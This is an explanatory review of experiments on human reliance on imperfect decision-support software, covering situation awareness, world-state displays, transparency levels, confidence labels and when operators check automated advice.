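Being able to judge each recommendation separately should matter most when the software's reliability changes. Liu also reanalysed a chess experiment in which the AI's accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Participants chose good moves on 70% of trials before the change, 21% of the first five trials after it, and 33% of the next five. They had learned how much to rely on the AI from its past record, which no longer matched its accuracy. A controller who can see the weather can refuse a bad recommendation without first seeing several others fail.

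### Whether awareness made the difference

The screens may have improved people's SA and so helped them reject bad advice, but the design does not rule out other explanations.

After participants had judged the conditions on Mars, the computer told them its own reading, which was always correct. A participant could have ignored the screens, remembered that the computer had called the conditions risky, and become suspicious when it then recommended landing. In effect, the groups with information received a second piece of advice that was never wrong. Researchers could separate the two by giving some people the screens, some the computer's reading, some both and some neither. The share of wrong recommendations they accepted might look like this:

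| | Not told the computer's reading | Told the computer's reading |
|---|---|---|
| No screens | 60% | 42% |
| Screens | 55% | 40% |

With these results, the software's reading alone would account for most of the 20-point fall, and the screens would have added little. That would matter outside the laboratory, where the software's reading can be wrong. If a faulty sensor misses a storm, both the reading and the recommendation may be wrong, and an operator who relied on the reading would have no warning that the recommendation was bad.

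The experiment's design also made the information very likely to help. The computer failed in certain weather, and one of the three screens showed the weather. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the errors so that novices could detect them. If the computer had miscalculated how much heat the probe could withstand, a map of dust storms would not have exposed the mistake. The result therefore applies to cases where the display shows the fact that makes the advice wrong, and a designer can't always predict which fact that will be.

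The researchers emphasize that their method shows people the situation before the recommendation, but they did not vary the order. Everyone who saw the screens saw them before the recommendation, so the experiment can't show whether the screens would have worked just as well after it.

The practice rounds may have made the benefit of world-state information look smaller than it was. Srivastava and Feigh required participants to get at least five of six practice decisions right before continuing. Someone with a 70% chance of getting each decision right would pass 42% of the time, and someone with an 80% chance would pass 66% of the time. If the information made the practice rounds easier, the group without it lost more of its weaker members, so its remaining members were stronger on average.

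### Agreement as a measure of shared awareness

Srivastava and colleagues studied shared situation awareness (SA), the overlap in team members' understanding of the parts of the situation they all need to know about. They inferred it from whether the participant and the computer gave the same answers. If both rated the conditions as risky and chose to abort, the pair counted as having high shared SA.

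The researchers call this measure crude, and its meaning changes between the experiments. Full agreement was ideal with the perfect computer, but with the unreliable one the researchers treated 60% agreement as ideal, because a participant who understood the weather should have disagreed whenever the recommendation was wrong. However, controller B also agreed with her software 60% of the time without knowing when it was right.

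A participant and the computer can also agree for different reasons. The participant might abort because of a dust storm, while the computer advises aborting because of the entry angle. With two options, a participant who tossed a coin would agree with the computer half the time.

Srivastava and colleagues concede that they could not verify that the information increased shared SA, because they had no comparable measure for people who never saw the screens. They argue that good teams have a shared understanding, so better performance must have come from better shared SA, which is the circular reasoning Flach warned about.

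They also claim that participants identified the computer's weaknesses, but they do not describe asking participants when the computer failed. Someone who aborts whenever the weather looks bad will reject the incorrect recommendations without knowing anything about the computer.

### Questions as a treatment

The researchers asked multiple-choice questions about the screens mainly to make people process each one, but also to check understanding. The questions look like real-time probes for Level 1 SA (perception).

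The same questions are hard to use for both purposes, because a correct answer doesn't show that a participant would have noticed the weather without being asked. The group without questions gave no answers for comparison. The significance test also covered all three groups together, so its small p-value could come entirely from the difference between seeing the screens and not seeing them, even if the questions had no effect.

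A simple remedy would be to hide the displays at the end of the last trial and ask everyone about the conditions. People who never saw the screens should do no better than chance. If the group that had answered questions remembered more than the group that had only looked, answering the questions had itself improved their memory. If the final recommendation was wrong, researchers could also check whether the people who knew the weather were the ones who refused it.

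He and colleagues tested something similar in a very different task. They asked 233 people to decide whether ten claims were true, using documents from Wikipedia and advice from an AI that was right on seven of the ten. Everyone saw the documents, but the four groups worked through them differently:

- The first judged each claim as a whole and then saw the AI's verdict.
- The second did the same but also saw how the AI had split the claim into three smaller facts and what it had concluded about each.
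- The third saw all this too, but first had to judge the three smaller facts themselves.
- The fourth did everything the third did and also rated how useful each document was. With three documents for each smaller fact, this meant 90 ratings over the ten claims.

The researchers report accuracy for each claim, which makes it possible to calculate the hit rate and correct rejection rate:

| | Agreement | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | Right decisions |
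|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole claim | 80% | 86% | 34% | 71% |
| Whole claim, AI's steps shown | 83% | 86% | 24% | 67% |
| Step by step | 75% | 80% | 34% | 66% |
| Step by step, rating documents | 72% | 74% | 32% | 62% |

Working step by step lowered agreement with the AI from 80% to 75%, but this drop does not show that it reduced over-reliance. Compared with the first group, people who worked step by step rejected more of the correct advice and no more of the wrong advice. The results were more favorable when compared with the second group, which also saw the AI's steps. Working step by step raised the correct rejection rate by 10 points relative to that group and lowered the hit rate by 6.

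Rating the documents brought no such benefit. It significantly raised mental load, and people accepted correct advice less often without catching more mistakes. Rating documents took far more work than answering the three questions about Mars, and it required people to judge whether a document was useful instead of pointing them to one important fact. A few questions about facts that could change the decision seem much more promising than a long checklist.

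The judgements about smaller facts were similar to probes, because the researchers could check them. Among the people who worked step by step, the half who judged these facts more accurately got 70% of their final decisions right, compared with 58% for the other half. The more accurate half were much better at accepting correct advice after an initial mistake (a RAIR of 0.59 against 0.41), but no better at keeping a right answer when the advice was wrong. This fits the idea that knowing the facts improves reliance, although careful readers would probably do better at both the factual judgements and the final decisions anyway.

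### Context against explanations

Designers who want people to catch bad advice often add an explanation of how the software reached it. Srivastava and Feigh compared explanations with world-state information, using the same Mars task and a computer that was right 60% of the time. Their data came from 180 people in four conditions: no support, world-state information, an explanation, or both.

The explanation was a single sentence shown with the recommendation, and it cited two or three of the charts. When the recommendation was wrong, the cited charts contradicted it or were ambiguous, so an attentive reader could spot the problem.

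People without support made the right final decision about 70% of the time. Each kind of support raised this to about 80%, with no significant difference between the kinds. Mental demand also rose with support, but trust did not differ significantly.

People given only an explanation switched to the computer's recommendation slightly more often than people given world-state information, either alone or with an explanation. Srivastava and Feigh conclude that world-state information prevents over-reliance better than explanations do, but several things weaken this conclusion.

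The condition with no support and the condition with world-state information alone reused data from the earlier experiments. Participants were therefore not randomly assigned between these conditions and the ones with explanations, and the groups may have differed in other ways. The fairest comparison is between an explanation alone and an explanation with world-state information, because both groups were new.

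The reported p-value is also wrong. For switching, Srivastava and Feigh report F(3, 172) = 3.469 and a p-value of "<<0.0001", but that F value implies a p-value of about 0.02. Some of the four groups probably did differ, but the evidence is much weaker than reported. The test doesn't show which groups differed, so it can't establish that explanations caused more switching than world-state information.

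Timing could produce the difference without any over-reliance. World-state information came before the first decision and the explanation came after it, so the explanation could improve only the final decision. Consider two participants who each finish with 80 right decisions out of 100:

| | World-state information | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right before seeing the advice | 78 | 70 |
| Switches, all to correct advice | 2 | 10 |
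| Right at the end | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 15 | 15 |

The second participant switches five times as often as the first, but she accepts wrong advice no more often. To show over-reliance, the researchers would have to count switches to wrong advice separately.

Equal accuracy also limits how large a disadvantage explanations could have. If people with explanations accepted 10 percentage points more of the wrong advice, they would have to accept about 7 points more of the correct advice to reach the same accuracy. The two kinds of support would then lead to different mistakes. This could matter to a space agency, because landing in a storm destroys the probe, while an unnecessary abort may only delay the mission.

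Participants without support took roughly 3 seconds per decision, which is hardly enough to read six charts and raises doubts about how hard some of them tried. If the figure isn't a misprint, either kind of support may have helped partly by making people slow down. Marking each chart as good or bad accounted for most of the extra time and also had a significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.014), although the text says that only the kind of support affected accuracy significantly.

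### Raw data behind alarms

An alarm is a recommendation to act. Even a fairly good alarm system produces many false alarms, because real faults are rare. Suppose a coolant fault occurs in 50 of every 1,000 hours at a chemical plant, and an alarm system detects 90% of the faults but sounds by mistake in 10% of the other hours. It will sound in 45 hours with a fault and 95 without one, so only 32% of its alarms are genuine. Researchers call this share the alarm's predictive validity.

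Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek studied how people respond to alarms that may be false in four laboratory experiments with 256 participants. When at most half of the alarms were genuine and participants had no other data to check them against, most participants left a substantial number unanswered. This "cry-wolf effect" was much smaller when participants could check whether an alarm was valid.

People therefore responded to alarms more often when they had access to the data, whereas information about Mars made people less willing to accept wrong recommendations. Both results make sense if world-state information helps people respond selectively. At the chemical plant, an operator who ignores half the alarms at random will miss 22 or 23 of the 45 genuine ones and respond to about 48 of the 95 false ones. If she can check the coolant flow and judges correctly 90% of the time, she will miss 4 or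 5 genuine alarms and respond to 9 or 10 false ones.

She has to make 140 checks to achieve this. If each takes half a minute, she will spend 70 minutes on them in 1,000 hours, which is not much at a plant. But a half-minute check could be too long for a controller with 27 seconds to act. The raw data also has to be reasonably independent of the alarm. If both come from the same broken sensor, comparing them will only make the operator more confident in a mistake.

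### Other tasks and other forms of information

In *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation* (2014), Rovira, Cross and colleagues had 17 people redirect surveillance aircraft and other intelligence assets at short notice. Participants worked by hand, with software that recommended a plan, or with software that also displayed the factors affecting how reliable its recommendation was. The software was right 80% of the time.

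Reliable recommendations improved surveillance coverage compared with working by hand. Performance suffered when the software failed, but less so when people could see the extra information. This supports the Mars result with a different task and research team. It is not a close replication, because the outcomes were coverage and response time, and because the display showed which facts mattered to the software as well as the facts themselves, so part of the benefit could have come from understanding the software.

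Srivastava and Feigh also summarise an experiment in which Srivastava, Kolb and Feigh varied how abstract or detailed the information on the Mars displays was. A simple display might just label the weather near the landing zone as dangerous, while a detailed one might give wind speeds at dozens of points. Task performance, shared SA and trust reportedly changed little between displays, and Srivastava and Feigh conclude that the information helps even in "overwhelming levels of detail".

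That conclusion is stronger than a non-significant difference can justify, because a detailed display might still do harm that the experiment failed to detect. The Mars task also had no time limit. Marusich (2016) cites research on complex, changing tasks in which more information did not necessarily lead to better decisions, and notes that even relevant information can overwhelm people when there is a lot of it and it arrives quickly. An air traffic controller handling fifteen aircraft faces those conditions far more often than a volunteer landing one probe in the Mars task.

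Professionals may also use information differently from novices. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) tested 32 professional pilots deciding whether to divert a flight to another airport. One kind of AI support recommended an airport, while another, called continuous support, helped pilots follow the situation and reason forwards to their own decision. Continuous support helped them think beyond the limits of the system, and they decided faster when they had it together with recommendations. Their comments suggested that they mainly wanted help with gathering information quickly. World-state information gave participants in the Mars experiments an extra task before each decision, but it can save pilots work because they already have to check the weather and runways.

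## How information about the automation's reasoning changes reliance

A pilot can know the weather and still not know whether the software that recommends an airport took it into account. Designers try to prevent this by displaying information about the automation's reasoning, known as transparency information. Many of the experiments on transparency involve uninhabited vehicles, because armed forces want one person to supervise several drones, boats or ground robots at once.

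### The three SAT levels on one screen

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which many designers of these displays have followed since. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes its levels. SAT Level 1 covers the software's goals, intentions and proposed action. SAT Level 2 adds its reasoning, and SAT Level 3 adds the outcomes it projects and how uncertain they are. The numbering follows Endsley's, but the SAT levels specify what a display should show about the software, whereas hers describe what a person knows about the situation.

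Here is a screen that recommends a vehicle to search a stretch of coast:

| SAT level | What it adds to the screen |
|---|---|
| 1: goals and intent | Plan A: send the drone. Plan B: send the boat. Goal: reach the search area as early as possible. |
| 2: reasoning | Drone: 20 minutes, no weather on its route. Boat: 22 minutes, plus 2 for the current. |
| 3: projected outcomes | The drone will arrive after 20 minutes and the boat after 24. It is uncertain how long the search will take. |

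The operator's map shows rain on the drone's route, which will slow the drone by 8 minutes. The software's advice is wrong because it doesn't account for the rain, and the boat would arrive 4 minutes sooner.

With SAT Level 1 alone, the operator would have to work out both journeys herself to discover this. At SAT Level 2 she can read "no weather on its route", look at the map and see the mistake. SAT Level 3 doesn't help her further, because the software calculated the 20 minutes from the same faulty inputs. Those inputs omit the rain, so the software also can't show that rain makes the arrival time uncertain.

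Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome, not all three levels. In this example, that would leave out the only line that reveals the mistake.

Experimenters also define transparency levels differently. Stowers and colleagues showed how heavily the software weighed each criterion only in conditions that included its reasoning. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, showed these weights to all participants, including those in the low-transparency condition. Moving from low to high transparency may therefore add much more information in one experiment than in another.

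### Whether transparency raises measured SA

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 papers reporting experiments on transparency in safety-critical work. Nine of them measured situation awareness. Transparency improved it in some and had no effect on it in the others.

In six of the 17 studies, participants responded to the software's proposals, as an operator does when deciding whether to accept advice. Only one of those six measured SA. In that study, SA improved with transparency when measured by freeze probes, but not when measured by the SART questionnaire. The freeze probes deserve more weight because SART relies on self-ratings, which are a poor guide to what people know. But one study is very little evidence of how transparency affects SA when people take advice.

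Experiments with licensed nuclear operators, reported in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2021), suggest that self-rated situation awareness depends on what the system displays. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, operators' self-ratings on SART did not change when the system reported only what equipment had failed. In another experiment, they rose when the system also explained why. The operators may have understood the plant better, or they may have felt better informed because they had received an explanation.

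In another experiment, the automation carried out whole procedures, and separate displays showed the operators its past and current actions. Transparency did not improve SA, and the operators detected fewer deviations in the process. The reviewers suggest that watching both the plant and the automation may have exceeded the operators' capacity, and that the separate displays drew attention away from the plant.

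A US Army study illustrates how much the result can depend on the choice of probes. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) had 45 students, in three groups of 15, monitor a simulated robot travelling with soldiers. The first group saw the robot's current resources, such as its battery. The second also saw zones that could help or harm the robot, such as areas where the enemy was jamming communications. The third saw all this plus the robot's projected resources and the uncertainty about each zone.

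Students answered each of eight questions 18 times. On the four questions that the researchers used to compare all three groups, the averages were 78%, 78% and 76%. The report's abstract describes no significant differences between displays on the SA probes, but the main text is less clear. A test of the four questions together was significant (p = 0.014), but none of the follow-up comparisons was. Boyce and colleagues take this as partial support for the idea that SA rises with transparency, but the averages don't support that, since the group with the most information had the lowest.

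This comparison left out the questions that the first group's display couldn't answer, such as why the robot's resources had fallen. On that question, the groups averaged 31%, 86% and 79%. Excluding it was fair to the first group, but it removed the comprehension question that the extra information was most likely to help with. The large gap on that question doesn't prove much, because it mainly shows that people can report a reason when the display contains one. None of the eight questions asked about the future, so the study could not detect whether projected outcomes improved Level 3 SA.

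Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, examines ships that avoid collisions by themselves under human supervision. To find out what navigators needed to know, he observed and interviewed 11 of them for a goal-directed task analysis, and he developed displays in workshops with five. In an experiment with 34 navigators, transparency affected SA and task performance but not mental workload. If every navigator used every display, an experiment of this size would have had about an 80% chance of detecting a workload change of half a standard deviation, so a smaller increase remains possible. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft count this among the experiments with experts that generally support transparency, but they also cite it when advising care in tasks that require urgent decisions.

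Pooled evidence is more favourable to transparency. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found that transparency increased users' SA and the accuracy and speed of their work. But the analysis counted displays of the raw data behind the advice as a form of transparency. Raw data, such as weather data, describes the state of the world rather than the software's reasoning, so seeing it may account for some of the gain in SA.

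### A test with 131 students

Better SA would be most useful if it helped people accept good advice and refuse bad advice. Early results on good advice were promising. Mercado and colleagues had participants choose between two plans for directing several vehicles. According to Bhaskara, showing participants the software's reasoning raised their acceptance of correct advice by 11 percentage points, to 87%. Also showing them information about uncertainty raised it only to 89%.

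Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft ran a larger experiment with a similar task, in which 131 students each chose vehicles for 200 missions. For each mission, students saw a map with two vehicles, their routes and symbols for things like rain. They also saw how long each vehicle would take, how much fuel it would use and how easily others could discover it, with percentages showing how much each factor mattered. A program called the Recommender proposed one vehicle as Plan A, and students had 25 seconds to accept it or choose Plan B. They then learned whether they and the program had been right.

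The Recommender was right on 75% of missions. When it was wrong, it had missed something on a vehicle's route, miscalculated its effect, or both. In the low-transparency half of the experiment, students saw only how the program ranked the three criteria. In the high-transparency half, they also saw which vehicle it rated better on each criterion, and bar graphs showing what it added or subtracted for each symbol it counted. If it had missed some rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the graph.

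In a tenth of the missions with correct advice, the graphs contained an error too small to change the answer. To succeed, students therefore had to judge whether a mistake mattered instead of rejecting the advice whenever they spotted one.

About half of the students also saw a label saying whether the Recommender was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. The main results were:

| | No labels, low transparency | No labels, high transparency | Labels, low transparency | Labels, high transparency |
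|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 85% | 91% | 87% | 91% |
| Correct rejection rate | 72% | 73% | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.79 | 2.18 | 1.83 | 2.13 |
| Bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.40 | −0.27 | −0.39 |

These figures come from the article's detailed results. A summary table reverses the hit rates for low and high transparency, but the statistical tests match the detailed results.

Transparency significantly increased the hit rate and sensitivity. It also led to slightly faster decisions, lower workload ratings and higher ratings for trust and usability. But it did not significantly change the correct rejection rate, and students still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations.

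Students became better at telling good advice from bad, but they also became more inclined to accept advice, so they did not reject more of the bad. Suppose a student's sensitivity rises from 1.8 to 2.15. If her bias stays at −0.25, she will accept about 20% of wrong recommendations instead of 26%. If her bias also moves to −0.40, she will accept 25%, and nearly all of the improvement will be in how often she accepts correct ones.

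Leaning towards acceptance isn't necessarily a fault. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly and the usual normal curves apply, the bias that produces the most right decisions is

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′,

where p is the share of recommendations that are correct. With p = 0.75 and d′ = 2.15, this gives −0.51, so the students could have made slightly more right decisions by leaning further towards acceptance. If accepting wrong advice were three times as costly as rejecting correct advice, however, the best bias would be zero. A designer therefore has to know the cost of each mistake before deciding whether the shift is harmful.

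The rates above imply that students made the right decision on about 82–83% of missions with low transparency and 86–87% with high transparency. They would have been right on 75% if they had accepted every recommendation. In 20 earlier practice missions without advice, they averaged 82–84%. The comparison with practice is rough because students may have kept improving, but it suggests that the less transparent version of the program did little to improve their accuracy.

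The graphs may have helped more with correct advice because they made the program's arithmetic easy to follow. A student who would have made a slip on her own could see why Plan A was better. But when the program missed rain, she had to notice that a symbol on the map was absent from the graph. A study could test this explanation by comparing wrong recommendations caused by a missed symbol with those caused by a miscalculation. If it is right, transparency should help people reject the miscalculations more than the omissions.

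The experiment did not measure situation awareness, so it can't show whether students who knew more about the mission used the advice better.

### Why confidence labels shifted acceptance without improving it

Advice the Recommender labeled "highly confident" was right 90% of the time, and advice it labeled "somewhat confident" was right 60% of the time. The researchers told students these figures, yet students who saw the labels did no better overall than students who didn't.

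Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft found that students did use the labels:

| | Somewhat confident | Highly confident |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 87% | 91% |
| Correct rejection rate | 74% | 64% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.53 |

When the program's confidence was lower, students rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the correct advice. The labels changed how willing students were to accept recommendations, but their sensitivity, or ability to distinguish good recommendations from bad ones, did not differ significantly between the two labels. The researchers argue that the shifts in acceptance roughly cancelled out because each label appeared in half of the missions.

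This shift is sensible up to a point, since people should need less evidence to accept advice that is usually right. By the formula above, the best bias is about −0.22 for the less confident recommendations and −1.22 for the highly confident ones. The students' bias was very close to the first value but far from the second. To make the fewest mistakes overall, they should have accepted almost every highly confident recommendation, including about 60% of the wrong ones.

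With a sensitivity of 1.85, the labels could raise the best possible accuracy only from about 86% to about 88%. An experiment that compares separate groups of 64 and 67 people could easily fail to detect a gain of less than two points.

Confidence labels can help more when low confidence changes what a person should do. McGuirl and Sarter gave pilots similar information about a system that advised them on ice forming on the aircraft. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, the system's advice was right 89% of the time when confidence was high and 25% of the time when it was low. Pilots with this information accepted bad advice less often than pilots who knew only the system's overall reliability. Some of them always disagreed with the system when confidence was low, which would be right three times out of four. In the students' task, even "somewhat confident" advice was right more often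 than not, so the label alone was never a good reason to reject it.

Confidence labels can also mislead operators in a way the experiment did not test. The experiment's labels were accurate on average because the researchers assigned them. Real software may report high confidence because it has missed a storm, and the label would then make the operator less likely to catch the mistake.

### Experiments that found no gain, or harm

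Other vehicle-selection experiments have produced less favourable results. Loft and colleagues charged participants for checking the advice with a calculator and varied how much money was at stake. Greater transparency did not make decisions more accurate, but it led people to use the calculator less and removed the extra time they otherwise took over high-stakes decisions.

Less checking with no measurable loss of accuracy could be a benefit. If the display already shows the arithmetic, repeating it is wasteful. But people may also have checked less because a detailed display looked trustworthy. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to look at cases where the recommendation was wrong and people skipped the calculator. If transparency was a good substitute for the calculator, people should have rejected more of these recommendations when the display was more transparent.

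Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found clearer harm. With more transparency, their participants were more biased towards agreeing with the advice, rejected fewer wrong recommendations and were worse at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones (lower sensitivity). Participants in the 2024 experiment also shifted towards acceptance, but they became better at this discrimination, which limited the damage.

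Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, report two more studies in which raising transparency from low to high sped up decisions but did not improve accuracy. When they combined the results of their group's work with this kind of task, they found that transparency improved accuracy, reduced decision time and workload, and increased trust.

The combined result is stronger evidence than any one experiment, and makes it unlikely that the 2024 gain was due to chance. But it covers only one family of tasks from one group of researchers. It also does not show that people caught more of the wrong recommendations, since accepting more of the correct ones would raise overall accuracy too.

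### When people check the reasoning

A display of the software's reasoning can expose a mistake only if the operator examines it. One theory is that people examine information when they expect it to be worth the effort. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft trace this expected-value account to research on how people monitor instruments and direct their attention. A simple version says that an operator should check a recommendation if

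P(advice is wrong) × P(checking reveals it) × loss avoided > cost of checking.

Suppose a wrong decision costs $1, a check reveals 80% of wrong recommendations, and the operator would pay 10 cents to avoid the effort of checking. If 40% of the recommendations are wrong, the check is worth 0.4 × 0.8 × $1 = 32 cents, so she should make it. If only 10% are wrong, it is worth 8 cents, so she should skip it. The theory requires only that she behave roughly as if she had done this calculation.

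Transparency often fails to reduce over-reliance, possibly because operators have the least reason to examine the reasoning of software that is nearly always right. They are also least prepared for a mistake when the software is this reliable.

Several results agree with the theory. When Loft and colleagues raised the stakes, people used the calculator more and rejected more of the wrong advice. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) varied how reliable the software was and told participants in advance. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, transparency helped people reject wrong advice when reliability was low but did not prevent them from accepting it when reliability was high.

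Recommendations themselves may also reduce the value of checking. Unlike most experiments, *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) separately varied how much additional information participants received and whether the software also recommended a vehicle. Both the information and the recommendations were sometimes inaccurate.

The additional information significantly improved the accuracy of people's choices only when it came with a recommendation. Yet recommendations made people worse at spotting when the information was inaccurate. The theory can explain the second finding, because an operator who already has a recommended answer has less need to know whether her information is right. The first finding is harder to explain, because people without a recommendation examined the information more critically and should have benefited from it at least as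 much. They may have detected problems in it without being able to combine the rest into a better decision.

Simply removing the recommendation is unattractive for a designer, because the operator might notice more errors in the data and still choose no better. Daronnat (2022), in *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness*, found that descriptive explanations had a more positive effect on people than prescriptive ones, which suggests using them as a middle course.

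The theory predicts the effects of confidence labels less well. Students should have had more reason to examine the transparency display when a recommendation was labelled with lower confidence, and so should have rejected more of the wrong advice on those missions without also rejecting more of the correct advice. They did take longer to decide, which suggests more thought, and they seem to have become more suspicious of the advice. But their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell wrong advice from correct advice, did not improve, and the effect of the labels on it was no greater with high transparency.

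The results are also mixed when people can choose how much transparency they get. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues let participants select low or high transparency for each mission. Participants chose high transparency on 41% of missions. They chose it more often when a mission seemed difficult, as the theory predicts, but the stakes did not affect their choice, which the theory does not predict. Being able to choose did not make people use the advice more accurately than a fixed display did.

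Telling people to check does not seem to work either. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), a message told participants whose trust was inappropriate to take their time and examine the display carefully. The message did not improve their accuracy, though transparency did. This could count against the theory, since learning that one's trust is misplaced should make checking seem more valuable. A defender could reply that the message did not change the payoffs. The theory can fit either result unless researchers specify beforehand how each change affects the value of checking.

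Researchers also need to measure checking directly. Most of these experiments inferred it from decision times and errors, but someone can spend a long time on a display without comparing the right parts of it. The calculator was a better measure because each use left a record. Researchers could similarly hide the software's reasoning behind a button and record when people press it, or use an eye tracker to see whether they look from the graph to the map and back.

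The students needed to make this comparison because the graph showed what the program had counted and the map showed what was there. In the Mars landing experiments, participants rejected more wrong advice when they had world-state information, which let them read the weather directly. The students had the equivalent information in every condition, and transparency added another display to compare it with.

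Designers could make the comparison easier by marking each map symbol that the software included in its calculation. Rain that it had missed would then be the only unmarked symbol on the drone's route. This follows the advice of van de Merwe and colleagues to build transparency into the displays that operators already use. Checking would also take less effort, so the expected-value account predicts that people would do it more often, even with reliable software. An experiment could test that prediction by giving half of the participants the marked map and the other half the same information on separate displays, then comparing how many omissions each half catches.
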